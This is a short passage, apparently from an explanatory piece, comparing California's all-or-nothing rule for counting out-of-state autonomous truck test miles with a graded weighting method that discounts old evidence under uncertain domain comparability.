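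A mile driven in another state therefore counts in full if the domains are comparable and not at all if they aren't. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' calculation is more gradual, giving old evidence less weight when engineers are less sure that the new conditions are no worse. California's rule is easier to apply, but domains judged comparable may still differ in ways that affect a detector, as clear days in towns A and B may. The minimum at least guarantees that a fifth of the test miles come from the state where the trucks will work, however comparability is judged.
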